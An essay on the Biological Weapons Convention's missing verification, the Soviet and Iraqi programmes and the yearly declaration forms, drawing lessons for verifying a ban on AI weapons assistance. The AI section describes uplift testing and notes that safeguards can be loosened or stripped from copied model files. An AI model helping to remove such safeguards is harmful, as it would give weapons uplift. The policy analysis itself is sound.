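# What the Biological Weapons Convention's Voluntary Declarations Teach About Verifying a Ban on AI Weapons Assistance

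## What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and what an AI ban would have to check

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states give up biological weapons, which spread disease, and toxin weapons, which use poisons of the kind living things produce. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It prohibits having these weapons at all, and it was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only their use, and several countries joined it while reserving the right to retaliate, so in practice it amounted to a promise not to use them first.

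The knowledge and equipment used to make biological weapons are dual use, meaning they also serve medicine, farming and industry. AI systems that help people make weapons also draw on knowledge with mostly peaceful uses, so the Convention is an obvious precedent for anyone who wants states to ban them. The precedent is not encouraging, because the Convention has no inspectors and its members rely mainly on voluntary yearly declarations to reassure one another.

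### What the members promised

Article I, the core of the treaty, commits each member never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventive, as a vaccine is). It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Article I does not list forbidden organisms. A laboratory may hold a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine against it, but keeping the same microbe for an attack, or keeping far more of it than vaccine work could explain, is illegal. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Because the ban doesn't depend on a list, it covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. The drawback is a blurred line between defensive and offensive research, which can look much the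 same from outside.

Under Article III, members may not transfer banned items to anyone, or "in any way assist, encourage or induce" anyone, including governments and armed groups, to acquire them. Article IV obliges each member to take whatever national measures are necessary to prevent banned activity on its territory or under its control, which extends the ban to companies and private citizens. The United States, for instance, enacted the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act in 1990. Each state picks its own measures, and the results vary. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that tracks these laws, has collected more than 1,500 laws and regulations but concluded in 2023 that gaps persisted.

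If one member suspects another of cheating, Article V obliges the two to consult and cooperate. Members have held two formal consultative meetings under it, at Cuba's request in 1997 and at Russia's in 2022. Article VI lets a member complain to the United Nations Security Council and obliges all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto an investigation, so a complaint against one of them or a close ally is unlikely to succeed. Only Russia has ever filed an Article VI complaint, in 2022, over a debunked claim about weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

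The UN Secretary-General can also investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, under rules based on a 1989 General Assembly document rather than the Convention. Those rules are in dispute. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked the Secretary-General in October 2026 to organise a review of them. The mechanism covers only alleged use, so it does not apply to a state that secretly builds a stockpile and never uses it.

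Two further articles offer members something in return. Article VII obliges them to assist a state if the Security Council decides that a violation has put it in danger. No state has ever invoked it. Article X promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The preprint *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each member decides what this means in practice, because no institution exists to define the article's scope or the standard for complying with it. Article X can also conflict with Article III, because equipment that one state ships to another for peaceful purposes may be what a weapons programme needs.

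Almost every state has joined. *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 member states and four that have signed but not ratified (Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria). Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor joined. Comoros and Kiribati were the latest to join, both in 2025. The treaty has no end date, though a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. About every five years the members hold a Review Conference, where they can agree on how to read the text and what to add to it. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

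### What the treaty leaves out

None of the Convention's fifteen articles creates an inspectorate, obliges a state to declare its laboratories, or sets up an organisation to run the treaty. The closest equivalent to such an organisation is the Implementation Support Unit, a small Geneva office that the members created in 2006 and pay for themselves. It supports meetings and collects the yearly declarations. The 2022 Review Conference raised the Unit's staff from three to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025). The same conference set up a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the Convention, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) shows the group still meeting in August 2026.

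The chemical and nuclear treaties are checked by agencies with inspectors, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has four office staff, none of whom carry out inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Its Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a yearly conference, an elected council and inspectors. The OPCW's published verification rules set out separate regimes for three schedules (lists) of chemicals and for other chemical plants. They also provide for investigations of alleged use and for challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another. Governments do some of the work at home. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers a year of British declarations, inspections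 and licensing. On the nuclear side, the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks its nuclear material. At the end of June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, and 144 of them also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more tools for finding what a state has left undeclared. *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, traces the model for that protocol to the 1990s, when Iraq's secret programme and North Korea's refusal to cooperate showed that the older checks fell short. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,300 facilities.

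One explanation for this gap starts from the intent-based definition in Article I. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a report on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website, praises the definition as resilient and future-proof, but it also calls the difficulty of proving malicious intent a critical weakness and attributes the lack of a verification mechanism to that difficulty. This is surely part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same general purpose criterion and still has inspectors. Its drafters supplemented the criterion with lists of chemicals and classes of plant, so inspectors have things to count and compare and can do much of their work without establishing anyone's intent. Nuclear inspectors likewise have material to account for.

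Counting is harder in biology because living things multiply, so a small lawful sample can become a large quantity. People disagree about how much harder it is, and the answer has changed with technology. James Revill heads the work on weapons of mass destruction at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) reports that a meeting of Convention members in December 2023 recognised possibilities that negotiators had lacked around 2000, including checks from open sources and microbial forensics (tracing where a microbe came from). He still sees a gap between what is technically possible and how the members view it. If he is right, part of the obstacle is political, and better instruments alone will not remove it.

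Inspectors do not guarantee compliance either. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain accused Russia, a full member of the chemical treaty, of repeatedly using nerve agents, which Russia denies. Inspectors also don't always find the cheating themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five international security arrangements for lessons about AI, recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA staff then went in, found Iran in breach and reported it to the Security Council. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such staff to send when defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological programme.

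### Transparency, verification and judgement

People often confuse these words, and a vaccine plant can illustrate the difference. A state might own a plant with large fermenters, the closed tanks in which manufacturers grow cells or microbes. The tanks could serve a weapons programme equally well.

Transparency means that a government gives out information about its own activities, such as the plant's address and a description of its products, and other states can believe it or not. Verification means gathering and checking information by agreed procedures to judge whether a state keeps its obligations. For the plant, an outside team could arrive under rules the government has accepted, read the production logs and compare them with the vaccine that left the building. The team might find that the tanks ran for 200 days in the year but that the vaccine accounts for only 120 of them (the figures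 are invented).

Somebody then has to decide what the other 80 days mean. Batches may have failed, engineers may have run trials, managers may have kept bad records, or the plant may have made something else. The inspectors have established a discrepancy, which is much more than the published description would have shown, but whether it breaches Article I is a compliance judgement that depends on the purpose of the work. Governments make such judgements using whatever else they know, including intelligence they will not share, and are influenced by alliances they want to keep. They also make them without any inspection, and then outsiders have little reason to believe them.

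### An AI weapons-assistance ban

An AI weapons-assistance ban would be an international commitment not to build or allow AI systems that materially help people make weapons of mass destruction. A small part of such a ban is arguably already law. A government that set up an AI system to help someone acquire biological weapons would breach Article III of the Convention, which bans assisting "in any way", and Article IV arguably obliges members to stop companies from doing the same. The law is much less clear about the case that worries people most, a general-purpose system that its developer built for ordinary customers but that is also good at helping customers who want to make biological weapons.

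As of September 2024, no state appeared to have accepted a ban of this specific kind. Wasil and colleagues reported that more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, had acknowledged the risk of misuse at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and that international coordination had got as far as defining risks and setting voluntary standards. Their survey does not show what individual states have agreed to since. Work on the Biological Weapons Convention itself does now address the subject. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by UNIDIR in November, counts AI-enabled risks among the threats that measures to strengthen the Convention must cover.

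The general purpose criterion does not carry over neatly to AI. At the vaccine plant, the doubt is about the owner's intentions, but the owner of a commercial AI system may only want paying customers, and any hostile purpose may belong to a user the owner has never met. A ban based only on the developer's purpose would catch almost nobody, so the definition depends on whether a system materially helps. A checker would therefore need to know which systems exist, how much help each one gives toward a weapon, and whether the measures that block that help stay on.

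An AI ban would first need an inventory of models, which would be harder to keep than a list of vaccine plants because a model is a set of files that somebody can copy to another building in an afternoon. The treaty would have to state whether the inventory covers only systems on public sale or also those that companies run in-house and those that armies keep to themselves. It would also need a rule on whether a modified model counts as a new entry. States will resist some of this. Wasil and colleagues expect the transparency that nations allow over AI to be roughly proportional to the risks they perceive, which suggests that a government that sees little danger will allow very little.

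The measure of help is uplift: how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a weapons-relevant task, compared with the other help that person could get. As a formula,

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success with the best other help available).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers give a harmless stand-in task to 100 volunteers with textbooks and a search engine, and 10 finish it. Of another 100 who also have the AI system, 25 finish, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. That figure depends on the comparison group. If a free system of equal ability is already online, the first group should have had it too, and the new system's uplift falls to about zero even though its abilities haven't changed. Taken literally, that rule would put the first developer to release a dangerous system in breach, but not the developers who imitated it. So a treaty would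 have to fix the baseline in advance, along with the kind of person to test, since the same system will help a beginner and a trained biologist by very different amounts. Even an agreed figure would leave open whether 15 points is "material", the same problem as with the vaccine plant's 80 unexplained days.

An AI ban would also have to check safeguards, which in AI, unlike in nuclear arms control, are the refusals, filters, account checks and access limits a developer uses to keep a system from giving dangerous help. A system may show high uplift without them and hardly any with them, so a test result means little unless the checker knows whether they were on during the test and whether that has changed since. A developer can loosen a filter for one trusted customer or turn off every safeguard for its own staff, and anyone with a copy of the model's files can try to remove the protections.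 Fermenters are hard to rebuild between inspections, but a developer can change an AI system's safeguards within hours without outsiders noticing.

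## How the ban came without verification, and how the Soviet and Iraqi programmes were exposed, 1968 to 1995

Between 1968 and 1971, the governments that drafted the Convention settled for a treaty without inspectors. British diplomats thought inspections for biological weapons could not work. American officials came to think they weren't needed, since they saw little military value in the weapons, and the Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. In 1973, a year after signing, the Soviet government set up a disguised organisation to develop the weapons it had just renounced, and Western leaders had no evidence they found convincing until 1989. Iraq, which had also signed, hid a smaller programme until 1995, when UN inspectors with far greater powers than an arms treaty normally gives exposed most of it.

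### Why the drafters left verification out

Britain proposed a separate biological treaty. In July 1968 its delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva that the Geneva Protocol needed a supplement and that biological weapons were the easier place to start. On 6 August Britain submitted a working paper, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's history *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971) prints in full. In the paper, Britain conceded that verification, as disarmament negotiators normally used the word, "is not possible in either the chemical or the microbiological field". Doctors and vets needed the same organisms that an attacker would use, and a state could grow them quickly and cheaply in an ordinary or makeshift laboratory. Britain therefore saw a choice between new obligations that nobody could properly check and no new obligations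 at all.

The British delegate argued that members of an arms treaty were entitled to be reasonably satisfied that the others were complying. Nuclear safeguards gave members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that assurance, but a comparable system for biology would have to reach every laboratory in every country. States would refuse anything so intrusive, the delegate said, and it would still miss violations. Fred Mulley, the minister who tabled Britain's draft treaty, made much the same argument to the House of Commons in July 1969, saying that no advance inspection could guarantee that nobody was making the weapons illicitly (Hansard, 1969).

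An inspectorate that caught half of all cheats could not guarantee compliance, but it might well alarm a government thinking about cheating. Sweden's delegate made roughly this case in 1968, conceding that perfect control was impossible and proposing a system that could grow by steps. States would begin by being open about their laboratories and factories. A body such as the World Health Organization would collect what was known and watch for suspicious build-ups, and governments would report regularly on their stocks, research, staff and plans. Other states could then question those reports, which the Swedes called "verification-by-challenge". Finally, scientists would visit laboratories, either by invitation or under treaty rules, which the delegate did not expect to be too difficult for biology. SIPRI tried something similar, sending people to biological laboratories in several countries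 to study how to check that nobody was producing weapons. The treaty included none of the Swedish scheme, but the reporting step returned in the 1980s as a voluntary measure.

Britain had nonetheless proposed some checks. Its 1968 paper would have banned research aimed at making weapons, given health authorities access to suspicious work, and opened that work to international investigation if necessary. A UN expert body would have investigated allegations, and members would have had to cooperate with it. Britain's 1969 draft still let a state that believed it was under biological attack ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The treaty signed in 1972 contains no research ban and no expert body, and it sends complaints to the Security Council. Britain's technical doubts cannot explain those omissions, because Britain held the same doubts when it proposed the measures.

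In 1968 the American delegate called verification a serious problem and suggested that a working group study it. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme without asking anything in return, and he endorsed the principles of the British draft. His diplomats then argued in Geneva that inspection was unnecessary. According to SIPRI, they said that biological weapons could not deter an attack, because answering one disease with another would be neither acceptable nor rational, and could not rescue a losing army, because their effects would take days to appear. So even if the United States knew that another country had kept its biological weapons, that would be no reason for anyone else to keep theirs. The diplomats also said that chemical weapons were useful on the battlefield and that giving them up would depend on proper verification.

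The claim that biological weapons had low military value was partly a public message. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker points out that secret American field trials had demonstrated the weapons' power to kill on a mass scale. He finds it plausible that defence planners feared poor countries would acquire a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, and that Nixon's renunciation was meant to mislead them into thinking it was not worth the effort. The American reasoning could still have been sincere, since a country with a large nuclear arsenal could believe that biological weapons were deadly and have no use for them. But that reasoning explained only why the United States could manage without them, and gave no reason to think that Soviet planners had reached the same view.

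None of this would have been acceptable if the treaty had also covered chemical weapons, so the decision to separate the two was important. Britain and the United States argued that biological weapons were more indiscriminate, that nobody had used them in war (Japan had in fact used them in China), and that few countries had put much effort into them. The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned states wanted a single treaty. They argued that armies delivered both kinds of weapon by similar means, and that banning only the kind generals did not want might make the other look legitimate. France warned that states might postpone a chemical ban indefinitely. The British government replied in the House of Lords, according to Hansard, that progress was more likely if the two were negotiated separately, and that its draft obliged members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Both sides had a point.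 The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993, 21 years after the biological treaty, but it provided for inspectors.

Soviet delegates at first opposed separating biological from chemical weapons and said that states should observe the Geneva Protocol. In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies changed position and submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. That August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts, which became the Convention with few changes. Complaints under it would go to the Security Council, where both governments had a veto, so the procedure posed little threat to either. Moscow had long treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying, and a dispute over inspections had helped to keep underground explosions out of the 1963 nuclear test ban. But Soviet refusal doesn't fully explain the lack of inspectors. Britain had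 given up on full verification in 1968 and the United States had called inspection unnecessary by 1970, so nobody found out how much inspection Moscow might have accepted.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and continued after signing the Convention. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian medical enterprise. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the later inspections, describes it in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* as a cover for offensive research, development and production. Its institutes worked to improve known agents and develop new bacterial and viral ones. According to Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, he and his colleagues assumed that Nixon's renunciation was a lie and that the Americans were secretly doing the same.

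Estimates of the Soviet programme's size vary, partly because people count different things. Alibek put Biopreparat's staff at more than 30,000 at its peak, and other estimates run to about 40,000. The usual figures for the whole Soviet effort, including the defence and agriculture ministries' laboratories, are 60,000 to 65,000. Many of these people were technicians, builders or makers of ordinary vaccines, and some did not know what the programme was for, so the number of weapons scientists was much smaller. On any of these counts, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history while serving as one of the Convention's three depositaries, the states that keep the treaty's official documents.

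An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals. A Russian émigré magazine in West Germany soon reported an accident at a military laboratory, and in 1980 the United States asked Moscow to explain. Soviet officials answered that people had eaten contaminated meat from the black market. This was plausible, since people can catch anthrax from the meat of infected livestock. Soviet doctors repeated the explanation to American audiences in 1988, and some Western scientists found it believable.

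A doctor could have told the two explanations apart, because anthrax from meat attacks the gut, whereas inhaled spores damage the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. Soviet security officers had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists kept tissue samples and notes, which showed chest damage in case after case. In 1992 and 1993 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each person had been on Monday 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, that ran south from a military compound. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

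Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 anthrax outbreak, acknowledged as Russian president in May 1992 that military work had caused it. The outbreak had raised suspicion within a year, but confirmation took thirteen. Even then, the outbreak proved only that the army had been handling anthrax spores and had let some escape. A government could in principle have explained work with the spores as vaccine testing.

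### Two defectors and an admission

By the mid-1980s, Kelly writes, Britain and the United States had "an impressive catalogue of intelligence information" suggesting that the Soviet Union had begun an offensive programme after the treaty entered into force. It had little effect because it was not strong enough to hold their leaders' attention. The leaders took notice after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. He could describe the work, the buildings and the people, and had no obvious reason to lie. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised his account directly with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

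A defector, supported by intelligence, exposed the Soviet breach sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded and fourteen years after the Convention entered into force.

Russia began to admit the programme after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In April 1992 Yeltsin signed a decree banning work that violated the Convention, and Russia's declaration of past programmes that year acknowledged offensive work up to March 1992. Alibek, who had left Biopreparat early that year, defected to the United States in the autumn. As Biopreparat's deputy head, he knew much more than Pasechnik about how the parts of the programme fitted together, including its production plants and its plans for war. His account described in more detail the scale of a breach Russia had already conceded, though outsiders could not check some of his more dramatic claims.

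### What the visitors saw, and why the visits stopped

Under pressure from London and Washington, Gorbachev had agreed in 1990 to let a joint British and American team visit Biopreparat. The two sides then spent months negotiating which sites the team would see, how long it would stay, how many people would come, what they could record and which vaccinations they needed. The Soviet hosts also had to define each site in outline beforehand. Kelly says all this gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories, which they called "legenda", for each establishment.

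In January 1991 the team visited institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. At Obolensk the hosts cited quarantine rules and kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and out of chambers for testing aerosols, the fine airborne mists an attacker would use to spread disease. There was a struggle over access to another chamber, built for explosive tests. At Koltsovo a technician admitted that the staff were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted him. Under World Health Organization arrangements, only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to hold the virus. In Leningrad the hosts said that test chambers were agricultural equipment and that milling machines were for grinding salt.

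The visitors left without a confession, or any document or sample that would have settled the matter. But the visits strengthened the case considerably, because aerosol chambers that can withstand explosions have few uses in medicine and the explanations for them were poor.

A Soviet team made the return trip in December 1991, to three military sites and a vaccine contractor in the United States. It found derelict weapons-filling lines, old fermenters, decaying storage bunkers and partly dismantled test chambers, left from the programme that Nixon had ended 22 years earlier. The Soviet side announced that the Americans had kept a mothballed capability. Kelly is surely right that this was an obvious attempt to match Western accusations. Still, a visitor cannot easily tell a programme that a state has abandoned from one that it has put into storage.

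The three governments tried to formalise the visits in the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992. It recorded that Russia had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines, closed its test sites and dissolved the responsible department in the defence ministry. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, provided the visitors respected commercial secrets, and to supply information about how it had taken the programme apart. Six working groups were to deal with the details. Western teams went to more Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited American and British pharmaceutical plants, including some owned by Pfizer.

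The process went no further, mainly because Russia would not let the visitors into its military biological sites. The defence ministry had run the older part of the programme, so visits to civilian sites could establish little about whether the whole programme had ended. Confidentiality was also a continuing dispute. Kelly found that commercial and defence secrecy dominated the early visits, that teams could not work through documents, and that the two sides quarrelled over sampling. Russia demanded reciprocal visits, so each new request meant that companies that had never made a weapon had to open their plants to Russian officials. Western leaders also had reasons not to push, since Yeltsin's position at home was weak and they needed his help on nuclear weapons. By the mid-1990s the visits had lapsed. In the 2020s the United States was still accusing Russia of keeping an offensive programme,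 and the military sites remained closed to outside inspectors.

### Iraq

Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not yet a full member during its earlier weapons work. It had lost the Gulf War earlier that year, and Security Council Resolution 687 set the ceasefire terms, which required Iraq to declare its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles and to let others destroy them. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect everything except the nuclear work, which the IAEA inspected.

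The Commission could go to any site it chose, without notice, and could take samples, copy records, question officials and install cameras. It flew helicopters inside Iraq and could use an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Commission was satisfied, and the United States and its allies were prepared to bomb if Iraq obstructed the inspectors too openly. No country accepts such terms voluntarily. Kelly, who led the Commission's first biological inspection, says that experience from the Soviet visits indirectly influenced its methods.

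Exposing Iraq's programme still took four years. In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. When inspectors arrived that August, it said it had done some defensive research. Later that year the inspectors visited Al Hakam, a remote, heavily guarded desert plant that Iraq said would make animal feed. They were suspicious but had no proof, and for the next two years the Commission gave more attention to missiles and chemical weapons, which were easier to find and count.

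The break came from growth media, the nutrient powders in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use them in small amounts to diagnose infections. Starting in 1994 the Commission asked governments and companies what they had sold to Iraq, and found that a single Iraqi purchasing office had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988. Iraq said that the media was for hospitals. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so

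39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years of supply,

for a product with a shelf life of about five years. The packaging was wrong as well, since hospitals buy such powder in packs of a kilogram or less and much of this had come in drums of 25 kilograms or more. The inspectors then tried to account for the whole quantity. Between the stocks they could see and the uses they could accept, they got to about 22 tonnes, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraqi officials said that they had sent it to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it after the war.

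The Commission reported in April 1995 that it did not believe this. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by bacteria, at Al Hakam and elsewhere. It denied ever putting them into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq evidently expected him to talk. Within two weeks it had admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin (a poison from mould), and had taken the inspectors to a chicken farm that held boxes of weapons documents. Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding them.

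American intelligence had suspected an Iraqi biological programme before the war. Iraq admitted producing biological agents five weeks before Kamel defected, because inspectors had suppliers' records that made its story untenable. His defection then brought out the filled weapons and the documents, which the inspectors had not found and might never have found. People who doubt inspections often credit Kamel with the whole discovery. Dick Cheney, then the American vice-president, cited the case in 2002 as a reminder that defections had often taught more than inspections had. Exposing the programme took ten years from 1985, when Iraq resumed serious work, and four from the inspectors' arrival.

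"Missing" meant only that the inspectors could not trace something, and it might no longer have existed, because Iraq had destroyed a good deal in 1991 without witnesses or proper records. The Commission demolished Al Hakam in 1996 but could never fully account for what the plant had made. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments treated unexplained quantities as evidence of hidden stockpiles, but the American-led Iraq Survey Group found none after the invasion.

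### Would verification have caught the Soviet programme?

Verification would probably have raised suspicion years earlier, but it is much less likely to have proved the breach. The Soviet Union might also never have signed a treaty that required verification.

The evidence that inspections could have raised the alarm earlier comes mostly from the visits of January 1991. The hosts controlled access and had months to prepare, but still could not give a credible account of their test chambers. Programmes of that size are difficult to hide from visitors. Inspections could also have helped convince other governments. London and Washington had a thick file by the mid-1980s but could not publish most of it, and other governments had little reason to take their word. Jenni Rissanen, in the same VERTIC yearbook, argues that a verification mechanism would leave less room for loose accusations and give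 members a legitimate way to investigate them. That fits the Soviet case, where ten years of American complaints looked to many countries like Cold War propaganda.

The 1991 team, however, knew where to go, because Pasechnik had told it which institutes mattered and what was in them. A routine inspector in 1980 would have had a Soviet list of declared sites and perhaps a few days at some of them. The methods that worked in Iraq would not have worked well in the Soviet Union either. Foreign companies had sold Iraq its growth media and kept the invoices, but the Soviet Union could make its own media. Alibek also described production plants that the programme kept on standby for wartime. An inspector comparing such a plant's inputs with its output in peacetime might have found nothing wrong, because the plant had not yet made any weapons. And a Soviet government at the height of its power would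 not have given inspectors nearly as much access as Iraq did after losing a war.

The Sverdlovsk outbreak is a much better test case, because investigating it would not have required a defector. Investigators who reached the city in the spring of 1979 would have found patients still in hospital, fresh autopsies and witnesses who remembered where they had been on the Monday of the leak. Meselson's team reconstructed the leak from far worse evidence more than thirteen years later. Suppose the treaty had included a right to investigate suspicious outbreaks promptly, similar to Britain's 1968 proposal for an expert body. Moscow would then have had to either let the team in or refuse publicly, and in both cases other members would have learned more than they did from the Soviet story about contaminated meat. They might still have disagreed about whether the compound was making weapons or testing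 defences.

All of this assumes a treaty that the Soviet Union would have signed. If it had refused, Bush and Thatcher could not have confronted Gorbachev in 1990 with a broken promise, and Biopreparat's founders might have built the same institutes with less need to hide them. That was Britain's argument in 1968 for accepting an unverified ban rather than none, and the Soviet programme does not refute it. The programme does show that the United States was wrong to assume that a state which signed would have no reason to cheat.

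## The annual declarations and what they ask states to report, 1986 to 2011

Members of the Convention agreed at the Second Review Conference in 1986 to make yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures (CBMs). They expanded the declarations in 1991 and last revised them in 2011. The declarations resemble the first step of the Swedish scheme of 1968, but without the questions and visits that were supposed to follow, so nobody checks what each government reports.

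### How the declarations grew

When the 1986 conference met, the dispute over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak was six years old and unresolved. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), members agreed on four measures intended to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They would exchange data on high-safety laboratories (measure A), report unusual outbreaks of disease (B), encourage scientists to publish (C) and promote contacts between researchers (D). Experts from 39 states met in Geneva the following spring to design the forms, and the first returns were due by 15 October 1987. The United Nations would not cover the cost from its regular budget, and the members did not explicitly promise to pay it.

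None of the four measures required a government to state whether it had a biodefence programme, meaning research on protecting people from biological attack. *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) lists Russia among the nine states that have filed every year since 1987, which must include the Soviet returns. The Soviet Union therefore filed every year from 1987 to 1991 while Biopreparat was developing weapons.

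The Third Review Conference met in September 1991, a month after biological inspectors first arrived in Iraq. Members extended measure A to biodefence programmes and added three measures, on legislation (E), past weapons and defence programmes (F) and vaccine plants (G), along with a cover sheet for states with nothing to report. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, call this the most substantial update the system has had. The 1996 conference did not change the forms, possibly because negotiators were considering whether to build the declarations into a verification protocol. The 2006 conference changed how states send and share their declarations, but members could not agree on new forms.

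In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference revised parts of Forms A and E, cut parts of Form B and dropped measure D. Members are still encouraged to share news of conferences and research exchanges, but they no longer have a form for it.

Nobody has changed the forms since 2011. Daniel Feakes, the head of the Implementation Support Unit, confirmed this to the members in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025), a transcript of the session. He described the 2011 changes as minor, so states are still filling in essentially the 1991 forms. UNODA's *How to submit*, the official filing instructions, lists the same six measures. Only Review Conferences have altered the forms, and the next one is due in 2027.

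### The six forms

A return opens with a cover sheet, which officials call Form 0. For each measure, the government can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". If it ticks the second, it gives the year of its last full declaration, and a reader has to find that older return. Feakes reports that some cover sheets are incomplete or don't match the forms attached to them.

The first part of Form A in UNODA's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012) covers laboratories with maximum containment, usually called biosafety level 4. Scientists use these laboratories for microbes that cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment or vaccine. For each laboratory, the state reports the name, owner, address and funding sources, including whether the defence ministry pays. It also reports the number and size of the containment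 units and describes the work in general terms, including the types of microbe.

States have to report very little about laboratories below level 4. A state without a level 4 laboratory ticks a box to show whether it has any at level 3 or level 2, and a state with a level 4 laboratory doesn't have to tick it. A country could therefore run a hundred level 3 laboratories and describe none of them. This is a serious gap, because laboratories generally handle the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague at level 3 or below, and Soviet scientists worked on both as weapons. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) suggests that countries without a level 4 laboratory describe the places where they handle their most dangerous microbes, but notes that the strict requirement covers only level 4 laboratories. Even so, about four in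 five of the laboratories listed on this form in returns up to 2007 worked below level 4.

The second part of Form A, on biodefence, is by far the most detailed. A state first declares whether it has a national programme. If it does, it describes the programme's aims, organisation and budget, including the share that goes to contractors. It also fills in a separate sheet for every site that devotes a substantial proportion of its resources to the programme. The sheet covers laboratory floor area at each safety level; numbers of soldiers, civilians, scientists and technicians; spending on research, development and testing; the microbes studied; any outdoor experiments with aerosols; and papers published in the past year.

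Someone reading several years of these sheets might see that a site had doubled its testing budget, or that a hundred scientists had published three papers. That would be a reason to ask questions, though secrecy is normal in defence research and proves nothing by itself. The form does not define a "substantial proportion", so a government has some freedom to leave out a small project at a large site. Governments also decide for themselves what is defensive. In September 2001, journalists revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and a small production plant from commercial parts, to study the threat. The US government considered the work defensive and had not reported it in its returns.

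On Form B, states report outbreaks that differ from the normal pattern. The criteria include an unknown cause, a disease foreign to the region, and a location near a laboratory listed on Form A. States give the place, the suspected source, the symptoms, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures taken. They are supposed to send a first report promptly and follow it up annually, although a link to a public health website may be enough. In 2011, the members noted that no universal standard exists for what counts as a deviation.

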